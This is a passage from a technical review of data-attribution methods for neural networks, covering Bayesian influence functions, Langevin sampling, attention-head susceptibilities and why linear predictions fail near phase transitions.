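Setting $n\beta = 200$ gives a dataset of 47,500 images the total weight of only 200, so this posterior is much broader than the one in Bayes' theorem. The implied damping is also heavy. At a damping of 50, directions with curvature 0.01 and 1 get multipliers of 0.0200 and 0.0196, so the leading term barely separates them and is close to plain gradient similarity. Any advantage over gradient similarity must come from directions with very high curvature, from the higher-order terms, or from how the sampler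 moves in practice.

The number of draws limits which influences are detectable. With 400 independent draws, an estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.05, and draws from the same chain are not independent. This noise hides the faint influences of single examples, although summing scores over many examples or prompts can recover some of the signal. Kreer and colleagues sometimes divide the covariance by the two standard deviations to get a correlation, which stops examples with highly variable losses from dominating. The correlation is easier to compare across examples, but it is no longer the derivative that the theorem describes.

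### Retraining tests and run times

Kreer and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-9 with about 2 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. They retrained it 100 times on random subsets and repeated the experiment with five seeds. Bayesian influence functions had about the same linear datamodeling scores as EK-FAC, slightly higher with less data and slightly lower with more. Both consistently scored higher than TRAK and gradient similarity, although TRAK used only one checkpoint instead of several.

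The scores varied a lot between seeds, but those of most methods rose and fell together. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the score is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples. Their formula for the score correlates predictions with outcomes across test images within each subset, rather than across subsets for each image. The score can therefore partly reflect which images are hard for every model, so it isn't comparable with scores from other papers.

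The Bayesian method did worse on a language model. Pythia-14M, which has 14 million weights, was fine-tuned on random halves of 4,096 Wikipedia passages, and each method predicted the resulting loss on 256 other passages. EK-FAC scored 0.221, gradient similarity 0.198, and the Bayesian method 0.110. The Bayesian score was the best from a wide search, so a user without retraining runs to guide the choice of settings could expect a lower one.

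Kreer and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the difficulty of sampling. The implied damping supports this explanation, since an accurately sampled covariance at that setting should resemble gradient similarity and score about as well. But they varied only the attention weights in this experiment, so the covariance may have missed effects that pass through the rest of the network.

The method's clearest advantage is speed on large models with few queries. Kreer and colleagues compared its run time with that of EK-FAC on Pythia models, using 400 training sequences and 18 queries on four GPUs. For the largest models, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster and used the same amount of GPU memory. EK-FAC first has to estimate the curvature, which they did using a million texts, and storing the result for the 2.8-billion-weight model took 41 gibibytes of disk space. On the much smaller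 ResNet-9, EK-FAC was about five times faster.

This advantage would shrink with more queries or more training data, because EK-FAC can reuse its curvature estimate, while the sampler has to run the model on every training example and query at every draw. With 2,000 draws, scoring the 5,900 bad-advice examples would take about 12 million model evaluations. The run-time experiment also involved no retraining, so it does not show that the fast scores were accurate.

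One set of draws also gives the influence of every training token on every query token. In Pythia-2.8B, the losses on "She" and the French "elle" rose and fell together, and so did the losses on "3" and "three". These pairs make sense, but Kreer and colleagues did not test them by retraining.

### Whether the sampler reaches the local posterior

The usual proofs that Langevin sampling converges assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. Losses with flat, degenerate minima often break this assumption. For example, if the summed loss is $5w^4$ and the step size is 0.02, a gradient step from any weight beyond about 3.2 overshoots the minimum and lands further out on the other side, and the next step is larger still. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) shows that the assumption fails for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices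 in a row, and cites earlier results in which such samplers diverge at any step size.

Without a proof, they checked the samplers against a quantity with a known value. Near a minimum, the volume of weights whose loss is within $c$ of the lowest value shrinks roughly like $c^\lambda$, and the exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. A sampler can estimate it from the average excess loss:

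$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\langle L\rangle - L(w^*)\big)$$

The ten-point example gives 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, which is half the number of weights, as it is at any minimum with an invertible Hessian. The flat minimum of $5w^4$ gives 0.25, because the loss constrains the weight less tightly there. The exact value is known for deep linear networks, so Hitchcock and Hoogland could test five samplers against it on networks with up to about 100 million weights.

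Every sampler gave accurate averages at some step size, but a substantial share of the plain Langevin sampler's runs diverged at the step sizes where its averages were accurate. Two variants based on the optimisers RMSProp and Adam, which adapt the step for each weight, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less. However, both overestimated the coefficient at less degenerate minima, while the plain sampler underestimated it at the most degenerate ones.

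Kreer and colleagues found that preconditioned versions such as RMSProp worked over a wider range of settings than the plain version. In a small language model, where the true value is unknown, the RMSProp version failed visibly when the step size was too large, but the plain version could return plausible but inaccurate numbers.

These results are encouraging for the mean loss, but influence scores require covariances between thousands of individual losses, which are harder to estimate. A sampler could get the average excess loss right but explore some directions too little, which would make the scores wrong for examples that depend on those directions. The trained weights are also rarely at an exact minimum, so the sampler can drift toward lower loss and produce draws that describe a model with some further training. Strong localisation limits this drift but also increases the damping.

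### Whether gradient descent resembles Bayesian learning

Even a perfect sampler would only show how the posterior responds to a change in the data. Kreer and colleagues expect their scores to predict the results of retraining only if the models produced by gradient descent are distributed approximately like samples from a posterior.

One argument for this is that the random batches in stochastic gradient descent add noise to every step, much as the Langevin sampler does. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), training with small steps and small batches settles into a posterior whose temperature rises with the step size and falls with the batch size, assuming the noise changes slowly as the weights move. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, object that the older version of this argument also needs bowl-shaped minima,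 which neural networks generally lack.

One paper models late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the weights spread more slowly than in ordinary diffusion. In this model, the weights' steady state within a region where the local learning coefficient is roughly constant is a posterior at an altered temperature. Across regions, training favours easily reached solutions more than the posterior does. The paper's experiments support slow diffusion and, to some extent, the match with a posterior.

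Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, describe further evidence about which solutions training finds. In work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, gradient descent behaves approximately like a Bayesian sampler. In experiments by Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues, the researchers drew weights at random until a network fit the training data. On very simple tasks, these networks generalised about as well as ones trained by gradient descent.

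Scherlis and Belrose consider it "likely false for real-world neural networks" that training samples from the posterior. Even Langevin sampling would take unrealistically long to cover the whole distribution, and gradient descent does not distribute probability within a single low-loss region as the posterior does. They find a weaker claim more plausible, namely that the chance of ending in a region is proportional to the region's size under the prior. This is a problem for Bayesian influence functions because the local posterior describes variation within one region, where they expect gradient descent and the posterior to differ.

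*A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) also notes that Langevin noise is independent for every weight, while batch noise has structure. In a model whose output is $u + v$, every example's gradient is the same for both weights, so training with batch noise never changes $u - v$. The Langevin sampler does change it, and the localisation term limits how far. This is harmless if the observable depends only on $u + v$, but it would matter for an observable that the training data don't determine, such as behaviour on unusual prompts, because the posterior then averages over possibilities that training never explores.

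Removing the noise does not reconcile Langevin sampling with gradient descent. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that the result can depend on the order in which the noise vanishes and the running time grows. Gradient descent without noise stays in the valley of the loss where it started, whereas a Langevin sampler with any noise eventually visits every valley and, as the noise shrinks, spends nearly all its time in the deepest. The localisation term avoids this problem by keeping the sampler near one checkpoint, but the scores then cannot predict that retraining on different data would lead to another valley.

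## Susceptibilities of a network's parts

Bayesian influence functions estimate how data affects a model's behaviour, but not where in the network the change would happen. The same covariance can help locate the change if the observable describes one part of the network. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, did this for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, with several working in parallel in each layer. If researchers knew which heads respond to which data, they might eventually trace a disposition to a mechanism as well as to a set of documents.

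### Letting one head vary

Let $v$ be the weights of one head and $u$ all the other weights, with stars for their trained values. The component observable is the excess loss when only the head may vary:

$$\phi_C(w) = \delta(u-u^*)\,\big[L(w) - L(w^*)\big]$$

The delta function $\delta$ selects the settings where every weight outside the head keeps its trained value. In practice, the Langevin sampler keeps $u$ fixed and changes only $v$.

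Without this restriction, the observable would be the excess loss of the whole network, which is the same number for every head. The restriction also prevents the other weights from compensating for a change in the head. For example, if the loss is $(u+v)^2$, $v$ can offset a change in $u$ and leave the loss unchanged, but with $v$ fixed at 0, any change in $u$ raises the loss. A head can therefore look tightly constrained even though the rest of the network could compensate for changes in it.

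The average of this observable is linked to the local learning coefficient $\lambda$, the exponent that describes how fast the acceptable weights run out as one demands a lower loss. With a single weight, one can read it off the widths:

| Loss | Width of the region with loss below 0.01 | Width with loss below 0.0001 | Shrinks by | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 0.20 | 0.02 | $10 = 100^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
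| $w^4$ | 0.63 | 0.20 | $3.2 \approx 100^{1/4}$ | 1/4 |

Multiplying the average excess loss by $t = n\beta$, the strength of the loss term in the posterior, gives the same numbers. For $w^4$, substituting $w = t^{-1/4}s$ shows that the normalising integral $Z(t) = \int e^{-tw^4}dw$ is a constant times $t^{-1/4}$. The average excess loss is therefore $-\frac{d}{dt}\log Z = \frac{1}{4t}$, and multiplying by $t$ gives 1/4. The same steps give 1/2 for $w^2$.

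When only one attention head's weights vary, $n\beta$ times the average excess loss estimates that head's learning coefficient. The heads' coefficients generally don't add up to the network's coefficient. For example, with the loss $(u+v)^2$, each weight alone has a coefficient of 1/2, and the pair also has a coefficient of 1/2 rather than their sum, 1.

Baker and colleagues describe a head's susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of its learning coefficient when the data shift. The two are related but differ because the susceptibility still measures excess loss on the original data. If a shift only steepens the loss from $w^2$ to $1.1w^2$, the learning coefficient stays at 1/2, but the average of $w^2$ falls by about 9%.

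The gradient of the excess loss is zero at a minimum, so the Hessian formula predicts that no example influences the excess loss. Elliott and Murfet show that its susceptibility instead depends on finer features of the loss, such as how the curvature changes from place to place.

### From single tokens to kinds of data

Let $z$ be a token together with the text before it, and $\ell_z$ the loss on predicting that token. The per-token susceptibility of a head is

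$$\chi_z^C = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\ \ell_z - L\big)$$

By the covariance theorem, this is the response to slightly upweighting that one prediction, divided by $n\beta$. As before, the response to a probe distribution $q'$ is the average of these one-example responses, because a covariance with an average is the average of the covariances:

$$-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\ L^{q'} - L\big) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q'}\big[\chi_z^C\big]$$

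Baker and colleagues checked this by estimating each head's response to each dataset in both ways. Their direct estimates used mixtures with 10% of the new data, so the per-token averages should have been ten times as large. The fitted slope was 9.8, and the correlation was 0.96.

A small average can hide large responses. For one head and about 163,000 tokens of web text, the positive susceptibilities summed to 128,026 and the negative ones to −130,095. Sums that nearly cancel are expected for data that resemble the training mix, because the average over the training distribution is zero by definition. On computer code, the same head had sums of 171,561 and −145,342. The sign can also depend on a token's context. In scientific papers, the head's susceptibilities for "to" were mostly positive in English sentences and negative in a typesetting command.

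A positive susceptibility means that upweighting the token would raise the head's average excess loss. Baker and colleagues also interpret the sign as evidence of what the head does. If changes to the head that raise the overall loss also raise the loss on a token, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative. They call this expression, because the head seems to help predict the token. If such changes lower the loss on the token, the susceptibility is positive. They call this suppression, because the head seems to work against predicting the token.

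The estimate they compute is less direct than this reading suggests. Write $K = L(w) - L(w^*)$ and $f_z = \ell_z - L$. Because of the delta function, the formula combines averages over draws in which only the head varies, marked $C$, with an average over draws in which all the weights vary:

$$\hat\chi_z^C = -\mathrm{Cov}_C(K, f_z) + \langle K\rangle_C\,\big(\langle f_z\rangle_{\text{all}} - \langle f_z\rangle_C\big)$$

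Only the covariance can be read as expression or suppression. Suppose the covariance is 0.01, which means the head helps predict the token, and the head's average excess loss is 0.1. Suppose also that disturbing all the weights raises $f_z$ by 0.5, while disturbing only the head raises it by 0.1. The estimate is then −0.01 + 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.1) = +0.03, which looks like suppression.

Ablation measures how the loss on a token changes when a head's output is set to zero. For two heads and two datasets, Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between this change and the susceptibility. They also found no relation between the susceptibility and each head's direct effect on next-token probabilities. They take the ablation result to suggest that susceptibilities carry new information, but it also leaves the interpretation of their signs without independent support. Comparing heads on the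 same token is safer, because the heads share much of the extra term.

### The response matrix

The susceptibilities form a response matrix with a row for each token and a column for each head. Principal component analysis can identify a few patterns that account for most of the variation in this matrix. Each component has a score for each token and a loading for each head, so it links a pattern in the data to a group of heads that respond to it together.

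An invented matrix with two heads shows how to read the result:

| Token | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Word ending | 11 | 9 |
| Repeated phrase | 9 | 11 |
| Word start | −10 | −10 |
| Space | −10 | −10 |

The largest component, the response that both heads share, accounts for 99.5% of the variance. The difference between the heads accounts for the other 0.5%, but only this difference shows that head A responds more to word endings and head B more to repeated phrases.

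Baker and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in a real network, a transformer with 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads each. It had learned to predict text from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, code, papers and other documents. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, standardised each head's responses, and analysed the two layers separately.

| Principal component | Share in the lower layer | Share in the upper layer | Main pattern |
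|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, repeats and closing brackets against word starts and spaces |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Repeated sequences against word endings |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets, less clearly |

All the heads in a layer share the response in the first component. Baker and colleagues interpret it as word segmentation, the task of finding where words begin and end.

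The second component picks out the heads responsible for induction, the continuation of a repeated sequence. If "Prior Art" has appeared once and "Prior" comes up again, induction makes "Art" more likely. George Wang and colleagues identified five induction heads in this network in 2024. Two in the upper layer copy the continuation, and three in the lower layer supply information about the current and previous tokens. All five had positive loadings on the second component, and the other eleven heads had negative ones. The signs imply that these five express induction patterns relative to the other heads. The second component also picked out the induction circuit in three more networks trained from different seeds, so the result is unlikely to be a coincidence.

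The shares of variance measure how much responses vary, so they don't show that word segmentation accounts for 99% of what the upper layer does. Some of the shared response may come from the estimator. Word endings, closing brackets and repeated phrases are often easy to predict from context, so disturbing all the weights probably raises the loss on them more than average. The extra term in the formula would then make their susceptibilities positive for every head, as observed. This explanation is inferred from the formula, and both it and the word segmentation explanation could be true.

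The imbalance makes specialised responses hard to measure, whatever its cause. In the upper layer, the induction component's standard deviation is about one sixteenth of the shared component's. Any response connected with a value might be even smaller. Sampling more tokens would not reliably reveal it, because all the tokens' responses are estimated from the same few hundred draws of the weights and share their errors.

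### Clusters in a larger network

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens from the Pile in 32 parts of Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. They standardised each part's responses, then subtracted each token's average over the parts to remove the shared response. To find structure in what remained, they linked every token to its 45 nearest neighbours and searched for groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to tokens outside the group.

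The search found 510 clusters. A language model labelled them, and the researchers reviewed the labels. In a random sample of 30, most clusters had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their tokens. Some clusters separate different uses of one symbol, such as an asterisk for multiplication and an asterisk for italics. Others group different words with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. A few group words more by meaning, such as one for months and seasons and one for "people" and other nouns for groups.

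Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by treating the data distribution as a combination of patterns, such as the tendency of a capital letter to follow a full stop. They prove that a token's susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the network's responses to these patterns, minus a constant. The weights depend only on the data, so tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar susceptibilities. A pattern can separate tokens only if the network responds to it. The full set of patterns in real text is unknown, so any link between a cluster and a particular pattern remains a hypothesis.

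They checked the clusters against features from sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M, because no autoencoders were available for the smaller model. A cluster counted as matched if one autoencoder feature was unusually active on at least 80% of the tokens sampled from it, and 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) were matched. Nearly all the matched features were active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters, so few matches came from features that are active everywhere.

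This is decent evidence that the two methods find some of the same structure, though Gordon and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the figure. A token can activate several features but belongs to at most one cluster. There were also about 98,000 autoencoder features to choose from, and some clusters contain only one kind of token, which both methods could find from the token's identity alone. The comparison doesn't show how often a simpler grouping, such as all the commas in legal text, would have had a match.

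A further test replaced the posterior samples with plain Gaussian noise around the trained weights to check whether the posterior mattered at all. The sampler settings imply a damping of $\gamma/(n\beta) = 300/3 = 100$, so the penalty for leaving the checkpoint was strong compared with the loss. If the loss had no effect on where the sampler went, the noise would work just as well. With the noise, the number of clusters fell from 510 to 288, opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters, and the largest principal component's share of variance rose from 71% to 87%. The shape of the loss therefore contributes something, although much of the shared response appears without it.

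The method found fewer clusters in larger models, between 241 and 358 in models with 31 million to 1.4 billion weights. Gordon and colleagues suggest that this is because sampling becomes harder and responses to more patterns blur together. When they measured distances with the larger models' susceptibilities, the small model's clusters were still tighter than random groups.

### Networks trained on physical data

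In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues retrained a network to test a susceptibility, which neither of these language-model studies did. Their network was a transformer with 15 million weights that learned to generate 16 × 16 grids by predicting them site by site. They filled the grids at random, occupying each site with a probability between 0.35 and 0.6, and kept only those in which a connected cluster of occupied sites ran from bottom to top.

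They measured how the network's loss at a given density would respond to a small increase in density. Early in training, this response was negative below a density of about 0.475 and positive above it, and it later shrank toward zero. This was mostly because the network fitted the middle of its training range best. They then isolated the contribution of critical sites, which must be occupied for the grid to have a path, given the sites already filled in. This contribution was positive at every density and largest at low densities. They took this to mean that low-density grids would teach the network more about paths.

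Retraining confirmed the prediction. Networks trained on more low-density grids learned to generate connected paths faster, and those trained on more high-density grids learned more slowly. Neither the loss nor the size of its gradient predicted this as cleanly, though a measure of similarity between gradients showed some of the same structure. The result is encouraging, but the experiment tested only the direction of the effect, not its size, and the observable was the loss of the whole network.

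Their other experiment did single out parts of the network. A transformer learned to predict the motion of colliding particles, and the researchers wanted to know how it would respond to data with more collisions. They had no separate collision dataset to mix in, so they tilted the training distribution:

$$q_h(x) \propto q(x)\,e^{h\psi(x)}$$

Here $\psi(x)$ is the total collision force in state $x$, so a positive $h$ gives more weight to states with strong collisions. The susceptibility is then a covariance inside a covariance:

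$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}_w\big(\phi(w),\ \mathrm{Cov}_x(\psi(x), \ell_x(w))\big)$$

For each draw of the weights, we measure whether states with stronger collisions have higher losses. The outer covariance then measures how this result varies with the observable across draws.

When only the attention heads could vary, the susceptibility was positive early in training, so more collisions would have raised the heads' average excess loss. It turned negative when the network's errors on colliding particles fell rapidly. The susceptibility of the whole network stayed flat, so the change appeared only when the observable was restricted to the heads. Hitchcock and colleagues did not test the collision result by retraining on tilted data or systematically study how the results depend on the sampler's settings. Both physical systems were synthetic.

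### From syntax to values

These studies measured responses to grammar, formatting, repeated text, grid density and collisions, but not to anything connected with a value. A value is harder to find than an induction pattern, because it is spread over whole answers to many prompts and may have only a slight effect on any one token. Pythia-14M is small and was not trained as an assistant, so it may have few values to find.

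The excess training loss is probably a poor observable for this purpose. If harmful requests make up a tiny share of the training data, a head could change how it responds to them and hardly affect the average loss. The covariance theorem allows other observables, so one could keep the weights outside the head fixed and replace the excess loss with the margin between a harmful and a safe answer. The susceptibility would then estimate how the data affect that margin through one head.

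The tilted distribution could remove the need for a separate dataset of, for example, reckless text. If $\psi$ were a judge's rating of how reckless each document is, the susceptibility would measure the response to slightly more reckless text. Hitchcock and colleagues point out that adding more such ratings takes little extra computation, because the same samples of the weights can be reused for all of them.

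The draws are expensive because each head needs its own sampling run. Baker and colleagues report spending about $2,000 on one checkpoint of a Pythia model with 410 million weights and about $5,000 on one checkpoint of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion. Both models have 384 heads.

Retraining also changes every weight at once, so a response computed with the rest of the network fixed may not predict how a retrained model behaves. One could test this on the bad-advice data by finding the heads whose harmful-answer margin responds most to particular examples, then retraining without those examples. If the method works, the retrained model should give fewer harmful answers, and restoring the original weights of those heads should bring many of those answers back.

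## Where linear predictions fail near transitions

Derivatives describe very small changes to the data, but anyone repairing a model will probably delete hundreds of examples or change a noticeable share of the mix. Carrying the expansion one order further shows what a linear prediction leaves out. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the change in the weight of example $i$, then

$$\phi(\varepsilon) \approx \phi(0) + \sum_i \varepsilon_i\,\phi_i + \frac12\sum_i \varepsilon_i^2\,\phi_{ii} + \sum_{i<j}\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j\,\phi_{ij}$$

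where $\phi_i$ is the influence of example $i$, and $\phi_{ii}$ and $\phi_{ij}$ are second derivatives. Linear response keeps only the first sum. The squared terms matter when the weight of a single example changes a lot. The products matter when examples interact, so that the effect of a group differs from the sum of its members' effects. Deleting a fifth of the 5,900 bad-advice examples involves 1,180 squared terms but 695,610 pairs. If the model is close to a switch between two kinds of solution, the response can be so abrupt that extra terms make the prediction worse.

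### How large a change can be

When a model's loss has only one minimum, linear predictions can rank large deletions correctly by their effect but still misjudge how big the effects are. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, fitted logistic regressions to five datasets, for tasks such as spam filtering and digit recognition. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data. They chose most groups so that removing them would change the model a lot, for example by collecting points with similar features. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing a group was between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predictions were usually too small.

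As in the ten-point example, most of the error comes from holding the curvature fixed. Koh and colleagues got much closer to the true effects by using the curvature of the remaining data, but this requires inverting a new matrix for every group. They also constructed cases where the pattern does not hold, so the good rankings depend on some property of real datasets that they did not identify.

In neural networks, linear predictions can fail for much smaller changes. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) dropped one example from one training step, kept the rest of the run the same, and compared the actual change in loss with the change predicted by differentiating through the run. When they fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.2-1B on instructions, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes fell from 0.67 to 0.28 as they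 raised the learning rate from 0.0000005 to 0.000006. For a small image network, it fell from 0.79 to 0.09 when the learning rate rose a hundredfold.

Deng and colleagues explain that each later training step adds an error that grows with the learning rate, and that these errors accumulate until training ends. The effects of early examples are therefore harder to predict than those of late ones. Some of the error may instead come from the efficient method they built on, which also approximates the curvature. Their estimate of the error requires no retraining and has a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the error's actual size, so researchers could use it to decide which scores to distrust.

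Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied MAGIC, which computes the derivative exactly, to language models learning arithmetic from scratch. Half the training data was web text and half was arithmetic, and the test was to add and then multiply, an order that never appeared in training. They tried to differentiate the whole 30,518-step run of a model with 86 million weights. The derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which multiplies it by more than $10^{50}$ over the run, so a small change would become large long before the run ended. Many of the scores overflowed. Limiting the derivative's size kept the numbers finite, but the linear datamodeling scores were only 0.17 and 0.22.

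The predictions were good over short stretches of training. The researchers took a model with 152 million weights at four points in training, continued each for 100 steps, and repeated this with random 1% subsets of the new data removed. The predictions scored at least 0.99 in three of the windows and 0.86 in the window where the model began to solve test problems. For the smaller model, the predictions scored −0.08 over a 400-step window. But the longer windows also used smaller batches, so the number of steps may not be the only cause of the lower score.

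### When group effects do not add up

Near-duplicates are the simplest case of interaction. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct for some interactions by expanding the observable to second order. If removing a group moves the weights by $\delta$, they predict a change of

$$\nabla\phi^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H_\phi\,\delta$$

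where $H_\phi$ is the Hessian of the observable. Since $\delta$ is the sum of the movements for the separate examples, the second term contains a product for every pair.

Suppose $\nabla\phi = (1, 1)$ and $H_\phi$ is the identity matrix. Removing either A or B alone moves the weights by (0.5, 0), and removing C moves them by (0, 0.5). Adding up influences predicts that $\phi$ rises by 1 whether we remove A and B or A and C. The second-order formula predicts a rise of 1.5 for A and B, because their removals move the weights in the same direction, and 1.25 for A and C.

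In tests on models ranging from logistic regression to ResNet-9, the corrected scores ranked the effects of group removals better than summed influences did. Heo and colleagues also used the pairwise term to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence did worse than random selection, because those examples tend to resemble each other. The corrected method beat the other selection methods on five of seven tasks. The method still assumes that the weights move in proportion to the change in the data, so it can't predict a jump to another solution.

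The arithmetic experiment showed a much stronger interaction. Starting from the point where the skill first appeared, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues deleted 3,200 of 25,600 blocks of text, either at random or by removing every worked example, and trained for eight passes. The model solved 148 of 200 test problems after random deletions and none after the worked examples were removed. Yet the average influence of a worked example was close to zero, because very helpful and very harmful ones were about equally common. After a random deletion, the remaining worked examples can replace the missing ones, but deleting all of them leaves no substitute. Format may explain part of the collapse, since only the worked examples were laid out like the test.

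### Two solutions in competition

These corrections assume that changing the data leads to a slightly different version of the same solution. It can also lead to a different solution, such as a general rule instead of memorised examples. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models with flat, degenerate minima, describes how solutions compete under the posterior. Let $W$ be a region of weights around one solution. For a large number $n$ of training examples and $\beta = 1$, its free energy is

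$$F(W) = -\log\int_W \pi(w)\,e^{-nL(w)}\,dw \;\approx\; nL_W + \lambda_W\log n$$

where $L_W$ is the lowest average loss in the region and $\lambda_W$ is the local learning coefficient there. The probability of a region is proportional to $e^{-F}$, so the region with the lowest free energy dominates.

The second term accounts for how much room a solution has. Only weights with a loss within about $1/n$ of the lowest keep much probability. Their volume shrinks like $(1/n)^\lambda$, and minus the logarithm of that is $\lambda\log n$. (The approximation drops terms that grow more slowly.)

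Suppose a simple solution $U$ competes with a complex solution $V$ that fits the data better. The log-odds of $V$ are

$$F(U) - F(V) \approx n\,(L_U - L_V) - (\lambda_V - \lambda_U)\log n$$

If $V$ has a loss 0.01 lower than the other solution and a learning coefficient 2 higher, its log-odds at 1,000 examples are −3.8, a probability of about 2%. The two solutions are equally likely at about 1,457 examples, and at 2,000 examples $V$ has a probability of 99%.

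Changing the mix can cause the same switch while the number of examples stays fixed. Suppose $V$'s advantage in average loss is larger on the probe data than on the ordinary data by 0.01. A shift of $h$ toward the probe data then adds $0.01h$ to the advantage, and with 10,000 examples the log-odds of $V$ rise by $100h$. Take an observable that is 1 in $V$ and 0 in $U$, so that its average is the probability $p$ of $V$. The derivative of this average is $100\,p(1-p)$. For $h = 0.05$, the results are:

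| Starting probability of $V$ | Linear forecast of the rise | True rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

From an even split, the forecast gives a probability of 1.75, which is impossible. The forecast from 0.01 is more dangerous because it looks reasonable. The forecast rise is the same from 0.01 as from 0.99, although the true rises differ by a factor of about 60. Higher derivatives don't help for the even split. Adding the next nonzero term changes the forecast rise from 1.25 to −1.35, and adding the one after that changes it to 5.16.

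The linear forecast is within about 10% of the true rise for shifts up to 0.011 if the probability starts at 0.5, but only up to 0.002 if it starts at 0.01. With ten times as many examples, the log-odds would change ten times as fast, and both limits would be a tenth as large.

Near such a switch, there may be no model with the average value. If $p = 0.3$, three models in ten have the value 1 and the rest have 0, so the average is 0.3. Predicting the whole distribution, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose, would show this split. But their method shifts each trained model slightly, so it would usually leave the number of models in each solution unchanged.

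### Peaks and changes of sign

If the posterior covers both solutions, the covariance formula does register the switch. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, call the two regions phases and split the covariance into a part within phases and a part between them:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\ell_i) = (1-p)\,\mathrm{Cov}_U(\phi,\ell_i) + p\,\mathrm{Cov}_V(\phi,\ell_i) + p(1-p)\,(\phi_V-\phi_U)(\ell_{i,V}-\ell_{i,U})$$

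The subscripts on $\phi$ and $\ell_i$ mark averages within one phase. The last term is the between-phase part, and it peaks in the middle of the transition because its factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at an even split and 0.0099 when $p = 0.01$. It is largest for the examples whose losses differ most between the two solutions, so a peak in influence could identify the data that a transition is about.

The between-phase part can also reverse the sign of the influence. Suppose $\phi$ is the loss on a query and its covariance with the loss on example $i$ is 0.02 in both phases, so the influence within each phase is negative and the example is helpful. Suppose also that switching from $U$ to $V$ lowers the average loss on the example by 0.5 and raises the average loss on the query by 0.4. The between-phase part is then $-0.2\,p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.01$ the total covariance is about 0.018 and the example still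 helps. At $p = 0.5$ the total is 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03, so the example is harmful. It becomes helpful again once $p$ passes about 0.89. If the covariance within $V$ instead has the opposite sign from the covariance within $U$, the sign stays reversed as $p$ approaches 1.

A sampler confined to the basin around one checkpoint misses the between-phase part because all its draws come from $U$. It behaves as if $p$ were zero, however likely $V$ is under the full posterior. Elliott and Murfet saw this in their simulated magnet. At low temperatures, the true distribution is a mixture of mostly-up and mostly-down grids, but their simulation stayed in one of the two, so the covariances collapsed. For 400 perfectly aligned spins, the covariance between one spin and the total is 400 over the full mixture and 0 within either half.

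They compare this with the local posterior of a neural network. Drawing more samples would not reveal the problem, and several chains started from the same checkpoint would give the same incomplete answer. The Hessian formula has the same limitation because it uses the curvature at a single point.

### Influence at different stages of training

Transitions can occur during training, when a network switches from one solution to another while the dataset stays the same, or as the data vary, which shows up when comparing finished models trained on different mixes. The free-energy formula describes both kinds only loosely, because it treats more training as if it were more data. Lee, Smith and colleagues call the link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent the main gap in their theory.

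One study of transitions during training began with a two-layer linear network that learned 15 features of eight living things. The network learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. Its progress on each distinction followed an S-shaped curve. Giving one item slightly more weight changes when the network learns each distinction, and this change in timing affects the losses most while the curve is steep.

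Upweighting the dog example lowered the loss on the sparrow while the network was learning to separate animals from plants, but raised it later, when the network was learning to separate mammals from birds. Bayesian influence functions, leave-one-out retraining and a formula derived for this network all gave similar curves for this influence over time. The match between Bayesian influence functions and retraining looks somewhat better than it should, because the researchers showed the sampler settings that matched retraining best.

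A further test removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data, starting at different times. Removing the dog raised the loss on the cat most around pass 3,000 and lowered that loss most around pass 6,000. These times matched the lowest and highest points of the measured influence, respectively. For the sparrow, the most sensitive period came earlier. The researchers measured the losses during the removal, so the test does not show a lasting effect on the finished network.

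These results support the claim that influence changes during training but do not confirm the between-phase explanation. The sampler stayed close to each checkpoint, and damped Hessian scores, which have no between-phase part, showed similar patterns. The S-shaped learning curves may be enough to produce the peaks and sign changes.

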